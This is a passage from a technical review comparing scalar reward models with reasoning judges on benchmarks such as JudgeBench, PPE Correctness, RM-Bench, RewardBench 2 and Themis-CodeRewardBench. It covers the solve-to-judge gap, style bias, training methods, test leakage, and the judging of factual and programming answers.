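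These totals don't show whether the models failed to judge the same problems that they could solve. Sun and colleagues looked at this item by item. They define the solve-to-judge gap as

P(j = 0 | s = 1)

where s = 1 means that the model solves the problem and j = 0 means that it picks the wrong answer of the pair. A model that always made use of what it could work out would have a gap of zero, while coin-flipping would produce a gap of 50%. The researchers measured several judges on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark whose correctness part pairs right and wrong answers to questions that have a checkable result. The models misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they had solved.

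When the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt, judging accuracy rose to around 95% for all the models. So the judges could usually match the candidates to a known answer, and most of their errors came from not having one. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between solving and judging to models solving problems less well when they have to evaluate answers than when they solve the problem directly. The gap is probably somewhat overstated for multiple-choice questions, since a model can pick the right option by luck and be credited with solving a problem it didn't understand.

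### When scores follow style

JudgeBench is a weak test of whether scalar scores reward good presentation over correctness, because the two answers in each pair have a similar style. RM-Bench, a benchmark of about 4,000 samples, varies the style deliberately. The correct answer is longer or more elaborately formatted in the easy setting, both answers have the same style in the normal setting, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard setting. A judge that chose only by style would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong.

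The overall RM-Bench score is the average of a model's accuracy on easy, normal and hard pairs, so it can hide large differences between them. A model that scored 95% on easy pairs, 75% on normal pairs and 40% on hard pairs would average 70%, the same as a model that scored 70% on all three. The first model would do worse than chance on the hard pairs, where the wrong answer looks better than the right one.

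Liu and colleagues at Skywork list overall scores for many scalar models. The older Skywork models scored 64.7% (8 billion parameters) and 67.6% (27 billion), and the best older open model in the list, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored 75.4%. In the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) scored 74.4% and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version scored 82.6%. Because all the V2 models use the plain Bradley–Terry loss and still output a single number, much of the older models' weakness must have come from something other than the scalar format. The overall scores don't show how much of the improvement came from resisting style and how much from recognizing correct content.

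Writing out a judgment doesn't guarantee better results on RM-Bench either. GPT-4o scored 73.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74.5%, about the same as the better older scalar models. Whitehouse and colleagues report 80.8% for o1-mini and 88.6% for DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length.

### Training judges to reason

Few careful written judgments exist for a model to copy, so researchers mostly train reasoning judges by reinforcement learning. The judge writes several judgments of the same answers, and a program checks each verdict against the preference label. Training then makes the judgments with correct verdicts more likely. This requires only the labels that a scalar model would need, and the judge learns through training what reasoning leads to correct verdicts.

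DeepSeek-GRM first writes principles, the criteria that matter for the particular question. It then critiques the answers against those principles and scores each one from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek began by fine-tuning it on sampled critiques, leaving out critiques whose scores disagreed with the label and questions the model always got right. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of +1 when the best answer received the highest score and −1 otherwise.

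At inference time, DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers up to 32 times, shuffling them each time, and add up the scores. With 32 rounds, the totals range from 32 to 320, so two answers that both get a 7 in one critique will often end up with different totals. Repetition doesn't help a scalar model, because it returns the same number every time. To filter out poor critiques, the researchers trained a second model to estimate whether a critique led to the right ranking, and they counted only the half it rated highest. This "meta reward model" is itself a scalar model, so the system uses a single number to decide which written critiques to count.

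The researchers also trained an ordinary scalar model from the same base, Gemma-2-27B, on all the training data that suited it. On PPE Correctness, the scalar model scored 66.7% and DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8%. DeepSeek-GRM's score rose to 60.4% with 32 votes and to 63.2% with guided voting. Its written critiques did better on some other benchmarks, which include chat and safety, and with guided voting it had a higher overall average than the scalar model (72.8% against 68.6%). The researchers suggest that scalar models may pick up hidden features of questions and answers that involve reasoning, while a generative judge needs stronger reasoning ability to examine such answers thoroughly.

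In Whitehouse and colleagues' breakdown by subject, more than half of the seven-point gap between the scalar model and DeepSeek-GRM without voting comes from programming, where DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1%, the level of chance. Excluding programming, DeepSeek-GRM with guided voting and the scalar model both score about 66%.

Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) obtained the opposite result from a similar experiment in *Reward Reasoning Model*. They started with Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length, using reasoning from R1. They trained these models on about 420,000 preference pairs, with a reward of +1 for choosing the right answer and −1 otherwise. For comparison, they used the same data and base models to train DirectJudge, which gives its verdict immediately.

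| RewardBench category | DirectJudge-7B | Reasoning judge, 7B | DirectJudge-32B | Reasoning judge, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Difficult chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Reasoning before the verdict added 7.4 points for the larger model and 10.5 for the smaller one on mathematics and code, where the answer can be worked out. In chat and safety, the effect was small and sometimes negative. Because the data and base models were the same, this is good evidence that written reasoning can improve judgments of correctness. But DirectJudge isn't a scalar reward model, since it sees both answers together. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024 also scored 98.1% in the reasoning category without writing any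 reasoning, though training on RewardBench's questions may have inflated that score.

The two experiments used different benchmarks and different kinds of control, so they don't directly contradict each other. The choice of base model may explain much of the disagreement. DeepSeek-GRM was built on an ordinary assistant, while Guo and colleagues started from reasoning models. NVIDIA's researchers had to switch from an ordinary assistant to a reasoning model before they could train a generative reward model successfully. If so, writing out its reasoning helps a model that has already learned to reason that way.

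Taking a majority vote over several attempts, or reasoning for longer, can make a judge slightly more accurate. On three parts of PPE Correctness (exam questions, mathematics and graduate-level science), the 32-billion-parameter judge from Guo and colleagues averaged 80.7% with one attempt and 81.7% with a majority vote over five. Voting corrects occasional mistakes but reinforces persistent misunderstandings. If a judge has a 60% chance of judging a given pair correctly each time, a majority of five independent votes will be right about 68% of the time, but if the chance is only 40%, the majority will be right about 32% of the time. Guo and colleagues also found that raising the limit on reasoning length improved accuracy on RewardBench at all three model sizes they tested.

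In *JudgeLRM* (2025), rewarding judges for longer reasoning did not improve their verdicts. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained small judges to score two answers from 1 to 10. A judge gained 2 points for putting the answers in the right order and lost 1.5 for failing to do so. It gained up to 1 more point for exact scores and another 0.2 for a correct and decisive gap between them. When the researchers added a bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, agreement with human raters stayed the same, and the F1 score, which balances missed and false classifications, fell from 75.05 to 71.34.

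The 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM had a higher F1 score than DeepSeek-R1 on the human-labeled test (75.05 against 72.48), although R1 agreed with the raters slightly more often. JudgeLRM was trained on labels from GPT-4 and tested against human preferences, so it could score well by making the same mistakes as GPT-4 or the human raters, and these results don't show that it judges correctness better. Chen and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning helped more in subject areas where more of the questions required reasoning, but this trend is based on only five areas.

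J1 used a much smaller training set of 22,000 synthetic pairs. For 17,000 ordinary chat requests, a language model altered the request, and its answer to the altered version became the rejected answer. The other 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems, with a wrong solution as the rejected answer. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues trained it on every pair in both orders, and in one version they gave the reward only if both verdicts were correct.

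Training the 8-billion-parameter J1 mostly made its verdicts more consistent when the order of the two answers was swapped. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 32.3% for the untrained Llama model to 42.0%, while its average accuracy in a single order rose only from 54.9% to 57.3%.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained judges that see one answer at a time, as a scalar model does, but reason before giving a score from 0 to 10. Such a judge can't be affected by the order of the answers, but it may give both the same score. The 8-billion-parameter version got 57.7% of the JudgeBench pairs right and tied on 8.0%. If each tie counts as half a point, it scored 61.7%, compared with 59.8% for the same model before training. Although it reasoned about each answer, the trained judge performed at roughly the level of the 2024 scalar models.

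### J1 at 60.0% and an 8-billion-parameter scalar model at 80.0%

Liu and colleagues at Skywork published a comparison in which Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored 80.0% on JudgeBench. The larger J1, a reasoning judge with 70 billion parameters, scored 60.0%. Most of that 20-point gap comes from the way the two scores were calculated.

The scalar model's 80.0% is an average of four equally weighted categories, while J1's 60.0% is consistent with a share of all 350 pairs. Counted that way, the scalar model scores 78.6%. J1 also had to be right in both answer orders. It scored 68.9% in one order and 72.6% in the other, an average of 70.7%. Of the 20-point gap, 1.4 points therefore come from the averaging method, 10.7 from the two-order rule and 7.9 from a difference in accuracy. The 7.9 points are about two and a half times their standard error if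 the two judges' errors are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

The comparison is simpler on PPE Correctness, because each judge sees each pair in only one order and guessing scores 50% for both kinds of judge. The JudgeBench column below shows the share of pairs judged correctly, with the two-order rule applied to every judge except the scalar model.

| Judge | Kind | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
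|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Ordinary assistant | 65.7 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Reasoning | 71.1 | 80.8 | 46.0 |
| J1-Llama-70B | Trained reasoning judge | 72.9 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 71.3 | 80.8 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 76.5 | 88.6 | 68.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 75.1 | 82.6 | 71.7 |

On PPE Correctness, the small scalar Qwen3 model scores 2.2 points higher than J1, a much larger judge trained to reason, and 1.4 points lower than DeepSeek-R1, the strongest reasoning model of the group. On RM-Bench, it is level with J1 and six points below R1. The JudgeBench figures for o1-mini and R1 come from Whitehouse and colleagues and are a little lower than those from Tan and colleagues.

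The second row of the table shows that long reasoning doesn't automatically make a better judge. DeepSeek trained this Llama model on worked reasoning from R1, about 800,000 examples in the original collection. It scored 11 points higher on RM-Bench and five points higher on PPE Correctness than the ordinary Llama model, which is also J1's starting point. It scored slightly lower on JudgeBench, though that difference could be due to chance. Reasoning may have helped it mainly to find easier errors or to avoid being misled by style, while the harder questions in JudgeBench were still too difficult for it. A judge that can't solve a problem will often argue confidently for the wrong verdict.

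J1's reasoning may also be too short. If the larger model wrote about as much as the smaller ones, it had to fit a solution, two checks and a comparison into about 500 tokens, when the answers it was judging average 560 tokens each. Its training pairs are also a limitation. The incorrect answers to chat requests were written for an altered version of the request, so J1 could learn to reject them for missing the point without checking any facts. The incorrect answers in JudgeBench address the right question but contain a mistake in the working. The training set also had no programming pairs with a known correct answer.

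The comparison can't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the Skywork models were trained on 26 million pairs, more than a thousand times as many as J1. It does show that 22,000 pairs and written reasoning were not enough for J1 to match the Skywork models on these questions.

### Rewarding the working as well as the verdict

Rewarding only the verdict can also reinforce bad reasoning. With two answers to choose from, a judge that can't tell which is right will still pick the correct one half the time, and training then reinforces whatever it wrote before guessing. In the algebra problem, a judge might choose B because B's layout is clearer and earn the same reward as if it had correctly derived 10.

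Sun and colleagues therefore split the judge's reward into 0.5 for a correct solution and 0.5 for a correct verdict. The judge must write its own solution before comparing the candidates. For requests with no single right answer, a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores the judge's answer. The judge receives the solution half of the reward if that score is closer to the better candidate's score than to the worse one's. If the scalar model ranks the two candidates incorrectly, the researchers omit this half.

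They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each half of the reward separately and with both together:

| Reward | PPE Correctness | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.7 | 37.3 |
| Own solution only | 53.4 | 44.5 |
| Verdict only | 62.5 | 30.4 |
| Both | 65.5 | 21.1 |

Rewarding the solution alone made the judge worse. The combined reward reduced the gap by 16.2 points, more than twice the reduction from the verdict reward. The gap fell more in mathematics, from 33.7% to 12.1%, than on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it fell from 44.5% to 32.5%. On GPQA, the trained judge still chose the wrong answer for about a third of the questions it could answer.

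A correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, and many requests have no final answer to check. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the 2026 paper whose judge scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, Wang and colleagues reward sound rationales as well as correct verdicts. This added more than seven points on JudgeBench, or about 25 of the 350 pairs. Like the result from Sun and colleagues, the gain suggests that training on verdicts alone had left some of the judges' ability unused. But the training signal takes more work to produce, because deciding whether a rationale is sound is harder than checking whether a verdict matches a label.

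## Performance on factual and knowledge tasks

Knowledge tests take two main forms. Exam-style tests use questions with one correct answer, and a program checks whether a response reaches it. Open-ended tests use ordinary requests, and a judge must detect false statements in the written answers. On JudgeBench's knowledge pairs, which are exam-style, the best scalar reward models of 2025 scored higher than the reasoning models. Other tests help show whether that lead is real and what might explain it.

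### Recall and calculation

MMLU-Pro, the source of JudgeBench's knowledge pairs, has 12,032 questions filtered from an older collection, MMLU. They cover 14 disciplines, including physics, chemistry and law, and have up to ten options each, so a random guess is right only about one time in ten. GPQA is smaller and harder. Specialists wrote its graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each, to be "Google-proof", meaning that people from outside the field would struggle even with a search engine.

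Some of these questions depend on a remembered fact, such as which cranial nerve carries taste from the front two-thirds of the tongue. The correct answer is the facial nerve, but a wrong answer might name the trigeminal nerve and add, truthfully, that it carries touch and pain from the same area. Someone who has never learned which nerve carries taste can't work it out.

Other questions require a calculation, such as "A stone falls from rest from a height of 45 metres. How long does it take to land, taking g as 10 m/s²?" The height equals ½gt², so t = √(90/10) = 3 seconds. Leaving out the ½ gives the wrong answer of √4.5, or about 2.1 seconds.

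Scalar reward models should do well on questions that test recall. For example, if the base model has learned the link between taste and the facial nerve, the reward model's score can reflect that link without any written reasoning. A reasoning judge that lacks the fact gains little by writing more, and may choose the trigeminal nerve after generating a plausible argument for it. Reasoning judges should do better than scalar models on calculations, because they can redo the arithmetic and compare results.

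This division isn't strict, though. A reasoning judge can recall related facts one at a time and rule out options, while a scalar model may detect the missing ½ if the answer shows its working. Many questions also need both skills. For example, calculating the stone's fall requires remembering the formula.

### Exam questions in PPE Correctness

PPE Correctness is a larger test than JudgeBench and includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built it from those two and three other existing benchmarks, which cover mathematics (MATH), programming (MBPP-Plus) and instruction-following (IFEval).

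Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini each answered up to 500 questions per benchmark, 32 times per question. Each benchmark's own checker then marked the answers. The researchers generally dropped a question if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were correct. They took about 128 of the remaining questions per model and benchmark, for a total of 2,555 prompts. As in JudgeBench, all 32 answers to a prompt come from the same model.

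For the pairwise test, the researchers drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, so random guessing would score about 50%. This gave about 2,560 pairs per benchmark, compared with 154 knowledge pairs in JudgeBench.

The table shows results for some of the 2024 judges. The researchers tried two prompts with the general models. The Arena-Hard prompt asks the judge to solve the question before comparing the answers, while the AlpacaEval prompt asks only which answer is better.

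| Judge | Kind | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | Scalar | 77 | 59 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Scalar | 70 | 57 |
| Athene-RM-8B | Scalar | 68 | 55 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Scalar | 68 | 57 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 64 | 57 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 54 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 | Prompted, solves first | 81 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompted, solves first | 73 | 56 |
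| GPT-4o-mini | Prompted, solves first | 71 | 57 |
| Claude 3.5 | Prompted, verdict only | 66 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompted, verdict only | 66 | 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompted, verdict only | 57 | 53 |

None of these prompted judges is a reasoning model like o1 or DeepSeek-R1, but solving the question first made a large difference. It raised Claude 3.5's score on MMLU-Pro by 15 points, from below the better scalar models to above all of them. The gain was 23 points on MATH, which is nearly all calculation, and seven on GPQA. The two prompts differ in other ways too, so some of the gain may have another cause. Still, the results suggest that exam questions test more than stored facts.

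GPQA scores were low for every judge, partly because of how the test labels answers. Guesses among ten options are right about 10% of the time, so the lower cutoff removes many questions on which the model was guessing. With GPQA's four options, guesses are right 25% of the time and easily pass the cutoff. Some "correct" GPQA answers are therefore lucky guesses with reasoning no better than that of the wrong answer, and to identify them a judge must be able to answer the question itself.

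Answer length doesn't help either. A baseline that always prefers the longer answer scored 48% on both sets.

Scalar models improved a great deal in 2025. Liu and colleagues at Skywork report that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 83.4% across all five parts of PPE Correctness, compared with 60.3% for the first Skywork model of that size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.5%. These averages include programming and mathematics, so they don't show that the scalar model leads on MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

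### False statements in ordinary answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges can find false statements in free-form answers to 475 requests that people had typed into a chatbot. The judge sees four answers to each request and must rank the one labeled accurate above the three labeled inaccurate.

Guessing scores 25%, because each question has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. A judge that picks the accurate answer over any single inaccurate one 90% of the time would rank it first about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), if the three comparisons were independent. A score of 73% here therefore shows much better judgment than 73% on a test with two answers.

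Nine models wrote the answers, sometimes with a hidden instruction to include subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers grouped the answers into sets of four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then chose the most accurate answer in each set, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which it disagreed with GPT-4o. The labels therefore record agreement between two language models. Nobody checked the statements against reference works, so an answer with an error that both models missed would have been labeled accurate.

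| Judge | Kind | Factuality | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | Scalar | 87.9 | 83.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Generative reward model | 87.2 | 72.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.6 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 82.9 | 65.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted | 82.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 81.3 | 69.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 73.3 | 75.0 |
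| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Scalar | 69.9 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | Prompted | 65.7 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | Prompted | 65.3 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 56.8 | 62.3 |

The experimental Skywork model, which was trained on the most data, scored highest. Its lead over LMUnit, which checks an answer against a list of written criteria, is about three questions, too small to be meaningful. Its 5.2-point lead over Claude Opus 4 is a little more than twice the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The regular Skywork model's 1.9-point lead over Claude Opus 4 could easily be due to chance.

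GPT-4o supplied the original labels, yet as a judge it ranked the accurate answer first only 56.8% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3%, although it had picked the accurate answer in every set that survived the filter. This is most likely because during labeling the researchers asked which answers were accurate, but during testing they asked for the best answer or for a rating from 1 to 10. For prompted judges, the test may therefore largely measure how much weight they give to accuracy when not told to put it first, so a low score doesn't mean that a judge can't detect the errors.

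Ratings also put prompted judges at a disadvantage, because the judges often give several answers the same number and then earn only partial credit. Malik and colleagues tried both ranking and rating and kept each model's better score. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost 19 points below the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini in mathematics (53.4% against 72.1%), which probably reflects the prompt or the scoring more than its ability. We should be equally cautious about its factuality score.

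Two features of the test could have made it easier for reward models. First, the four answers can come from different models, so a judge might do well by recognizing the style of a model that is usually accurate. This is a smaller worry because Malik and colleagues found that scores were highly correlated with those on sets in which one model wrote all four answers. Second, the researchers used deliberately planted errors in a little over half of the test, and reward models caught these more easily than natural errors. The scores therefore probably overstate how well reward models would catch the mistakes assistants make by accident.

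The mathematics scores offer some support for separating recall from calculation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, did much better in mathematics than in factuality, while the regular Skywork-V2 model did better in factuality. But Claude Opus 4 also did better in factuality, like the scalar models, and so did GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it answers. The kind of judge therefore doesn't reliably predict which of the two scores will be higher.

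### Results from 2026

RewardBench 2, PPE Correctness and JudgeBench were still in use in September 2026, when *Diffusion Reward Models* listed them among its tests. By then, most of the judges in both tables had successors.

*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) compares judges on longer answers and includes a question-answering section. Most of its best performers are scalar models, while many strong general models rank in the middle. Claude Opus 4 scored 57.1% in question answering, the lowest of its five category scores, and 80.1% in reasoning. This fits the 2025 results, but it is weaker evidence of how well models judge facts, since a long answer can also be better because it covers more or is clearly organized.

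The JudgeBench results that Cao and colleagues published in 2026 suggest the opposite. They don't include a separate knowledge score, but the overall scores set a lower bound on it. Kimi-K3 got 6.5% of its JudgeBench pairs wrong. If knowledge pairs made up 44% of its sample, as they do in the full benchmark, it judged at least about 85% of them correctly, even if all its errors were on knowledge pairs. The experimental Skywork model scored 79.9%. The same calculation gives Qwen3.6-27B a minimum of about 79%.

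The reward models' lead in knowledge probably no longer holds against the strongest general models of 2026, though the sample is small and the benchmark had been public for some time. The lead is a 2025 result against reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

### Was the 2025 lead real?

On JudgeBench's knowledge pairs, the experimental Skywork model was 19 pairs ahead of o3-mini (high), but the two-order rule applied only to o3-mini. If o3-mini contradicted itself on 38 of the 154 pairs, or about a quarter, its average accuracy in a single order would equal the Skywork model's score. The larger J1 judge contradicted itself on about a fifth of all JudgeBench pairs, so the scoring rule could account for much of the lead, though probably not all. The Skywork-V2 model also averaged higher than DeepSeek-R1 on PPE Correctness, where this rule doesn't apply, which suggests that the scalar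 models had a real advantage.

### Do stored facts suffice?

One explanation for the lead is that knowledge questions depend mostly on knowing facts, so a reasoning judge gains little from its extra reasoning. The results for o3-mini fit this explanation, since extra reasoning effort helped it much less on the knowledge pairs than on the reasoning and coding pairs.

The effect of model size is also consistent with this, since larger models can store more facts. Liu and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on the same data. Between the 0.6-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 versions, the factuality score on RewardBench 2 rose from 58.2% to 79.8%, while the mathematics score rose only from 71.6% to 77.0%. The gap between the two gains was smaller for the Llama versions, where factuality rose by 24 points and mathematics by 18 from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

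Stored facts may explain how a small scalar model can compete on these questions, but they don't explain why it would win. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and surely holds many more facts than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, yet it did far worse on the knowledge pairs than the best reward models. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024 did no better than DeepSeek-R1, so the later models must have learned to make better use of similar stored knowledge. Claude 3.5 gained 15 points on MMLU-Pro by solving the questions first, which is further evidence that working through a question helps.

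Comparing disciplines would test more directly whether recall explains the lead. If it does, the lead should be large in subjects such as law and history, and small or absent in physics and engineering. But Liu and colleagues give one knowledge score per judge, and Frick and colleagues give one score for all of MMLU-Pro, so neither breaks the results down by subject. JudgeBench is poorly suited to this comparison because it has only 11 pairs per discipline. Even a score on four disciplines combined, or 44 pairs, would have a standard error of about seven points. PPE Correctness, with about 512 MMLU-Pro prompts, would be better suited.

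### Did the training data favor knowledge?

Another explanation is that the preference data contained many factual questions. In the Skywork-V2 data, requests for information are the largest category, at about 40%. Liu and colleagues attribute their models' higher factuality scores to the amount of data and the richness of its information.

Malik and colleagues tested whether the training data matter by training reward models from the same base models on either the 2024 Skywork collection, which has 80,000 pairs, or the preference data for the Tulu 3 assistant, which has about 270,000. For each combination of base model and dataset, they report the best model from several training runs.

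| Base model | Factuality with Skywork data | Factuality with Tulu data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.5 | 75.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 60.6 | 69.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 62.9 | 74.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 60.2 | 72.4 |

With every base model, training on the Tulu data gave higher factuality scores, by 8.5 to 12.9 points, so training data can make a large difference to how well a reward model recognizes accurate answers. But the number of factual questions may not explain the gain, because the Tulu dataset is also more than three times as large. GPT-4o also chose the dataset's preferred answers and supplied the first labels for the factuality test, so reward models trained on those choices may have learned to agree with GPT-4o as well as to recognize facts.

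The large share of factual questions also can't explain why reward models led in knowledge but not in programming. Programming makes up about a third of the Skywork-V2 data, and on JudgeBench the 2025 model improved on the 2024 model more in coding than in knowledge. The reward models still finished behind o3-mini (high) in coding. A better explanation is that good data raised the reward models' scores in both subjects, but written reasoning gave the reasoning models a much bigger advantage in programming than in knowledge.

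### Could test material have leaked into training?

Reward models would also score well if their training data included the test questions. Lambert lists several known cases of such leaks in preference data, including an overlap between the widely used dataset UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Researchers found these overlaps by searching for training prompts that shared eight consecutive words or word pieces with a test prompt.

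Skywork's first preference dataset had a similar problem. The RewardBench team warned that about 5,000 of the dataset's prompts might overlap with their benchmark. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that the developers removed the affected pairs, leaving 77,000 of the original 80,000, and retrained the models. The RewardBench scores rose slightly, from 92.5% to 93.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the 27-billion-parameter one, so overlap doesn't always raise scores, though it is still a reason for suspicion.

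For the V2 models, Liu and colleagues removed any training example that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with the first prompt of a test item in any of their benchmarks. They later looked for shorter runs, down to five, and searched the answers as well as the prompts. Short runs produce many false alarms because phrases such as "which of the following is true" are common, so they had a large language model, Qwen3-235B, review the new matches. They concluded that none was a real leak.

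These checks make verbatim copying unlikely, but a reworded question could still get through. A training example might ask how many seconds a pebble takes to fall from a 45-metre cliff, with gravity rounded to ten. It would teach the same solution as the question about the stone without sharing any long run of words. Even if a short run matched, the example would be caught only if the reviewing model identified the two as the same question.

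The checks also don't cover the data the base model was trained on before Skywork began its own training. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for leaked test material across 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce entire test questions and their reference answers. Giving those examples no credit lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. A reward model built on such a base could recognize a correct answer from memory, even if its preference data contained no test material.

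A judge that has memorized a leaked answer key could outscore one that solves the questions properly. If the key to an exam question is wrong, JudgeBench labels the wrong answer as correct, so a judge that works out the true answer loses the point.

There are two good reasons to doubt that such leaks explain the whole lead. First, the 2024 Skywork model had a base of the same size and family as the regular 2025 model, but scored 17.5 points lower on the knowledge pairs. Whatever the base had memorized was therefore not enough by itself, although better training may have made it more useful. Second, the regular 2025 model also did well on RewardBench 2's factuality test, for which Malik and colleagues used previously unpublished real requests. The Llama base model dates from 2024, so it can't have learned the test from a benchmark released in June 2025.

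Reasoning models also learn from web text, so a leak of test questions before preference training could have helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as much as the reward models. A leak could explain the reward models' lead only if it helped them more, as a leak in the preference data could. The most important possibility that Skywork's checks leave open is therefore that the preference data contain reworded test questions. New exam questions written after all the judges had finished training would be a better test.

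## Performance on programming tasks

On JudgeBench, reasoning models had their clearest lead over reward models in programming, but that result is based on 42 pairs. Two later tests, each with thousands of pairs of programs, seem to have opposite results. Scalar reward models score well above judges that write out their reasoning on Themis-CodeRewardBench, but well below reasoning models on CodeJudgeBench. Much of this conflict comes from differences in how the judges give their verdicts and where the wrong programs come from.

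### Two programs and the input that separates them

Suppose the task is to take a list of daily gains and losses and return the largest total over one or more consecutive days. Here are two candidates:

```python
def best_total_a(days):
    best = current = 0
    for x in days:
        current = max(x, current + x)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best

def best_total_b(days):
    best = current = days[0]
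    for x in days[1:]:
        current = max(x, current + x)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

Both programs use the same method. `current` is the best total for a run of days ending today, and `best` is the highest value of `current` so far. The only real difference is the starting value, which is zero in program A and the first day's figure in program B.

For the list 4, −1, 2, `current` takes the values 4, 3 and 5 in both programs, and both return 5. For the list −3, −1, −2, `current` takes the values −3, −1 and −2 in both. Program B returns −1, which is correct, because the task requires at least one day and −1 is the smallest loss. Program A returns 0, because none of the three values is higher than its starting value of 0.

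Program A fails only when every number is negative. If each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, about one in a thousand random lists of ten numbers will expose the error. A judge that only reads the code has to connect the words "one or more" in the task with the zero in the first line of the function, think of a list where the two conflict, and trace it through the loop. Writing its own solution first helps the judge only if that solution avoids the same mistake.

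### HumanEvalPack

Older tests mostly contain errors that are easier to spot. HumanEvalPack has solutions in several languages to HumanEval, a 2021 collection of short programming exercises, and pairs each solution with a copy that has a bug inserted by hand. The judge has to prefer the original.

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested about 50 reward models on 628 of these pairs. Skywork's smallest V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got 94.0% right. AceMath-72B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, got 99.2%, and the best model missed only one pair. Because a small general model and a mathematics model both score close to 100%, the test can no longer show which judges are good at programming. Paul and colleagues add that earlier reward-model benchmarks rely heavily on simple, dated sets like this one, so a high coding score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of skill.

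### Themis-CodeRewardBench

In May 2026, Paul and colleagues published Themis-CodeRewardBench, a harder test with 8,866 pairs of programs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Each pair tests one of five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security. More than half of the pairs (4,778) test functional correctness.

About two thirds of the correctness pairs come from programming contests and practice sites, where a buggy program is paired with a repaired one. Another 825 come from software projects on GitHub. For these, the researchers looked for commits (recorded code changes) that altered a single file and that the project had accepted. Several language models checked that each change had one clear purpose. The version before the change became the rejected answer, and the version after it became the chosen one. A language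 model then wrote a task description for each pair, since the developers had left no prompt.

Another 37 pairs test partial correctness. In each pair, the wrong program passes most but not all of the task's tests.

The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge preferred the correct program. The contest column combines the published scores for two of the benchmark's sources. The last column also includes 134 pairs from another debugging collection.

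| Judge | Kind | HumanEvalPack (628) | Contest code (3,154) | GitHub commits (825) | Partly correct (37) | All correctness pairs (4,778) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | Scalar | 99.8 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 89.2 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Scalar | 98.6 | 90.4 | 75.8 | 56.8 | 88.8 |
| CodeScaler-8B | Scalar | 99.0 | 88.3 | 75.9 | 43.2 | 87.4 |
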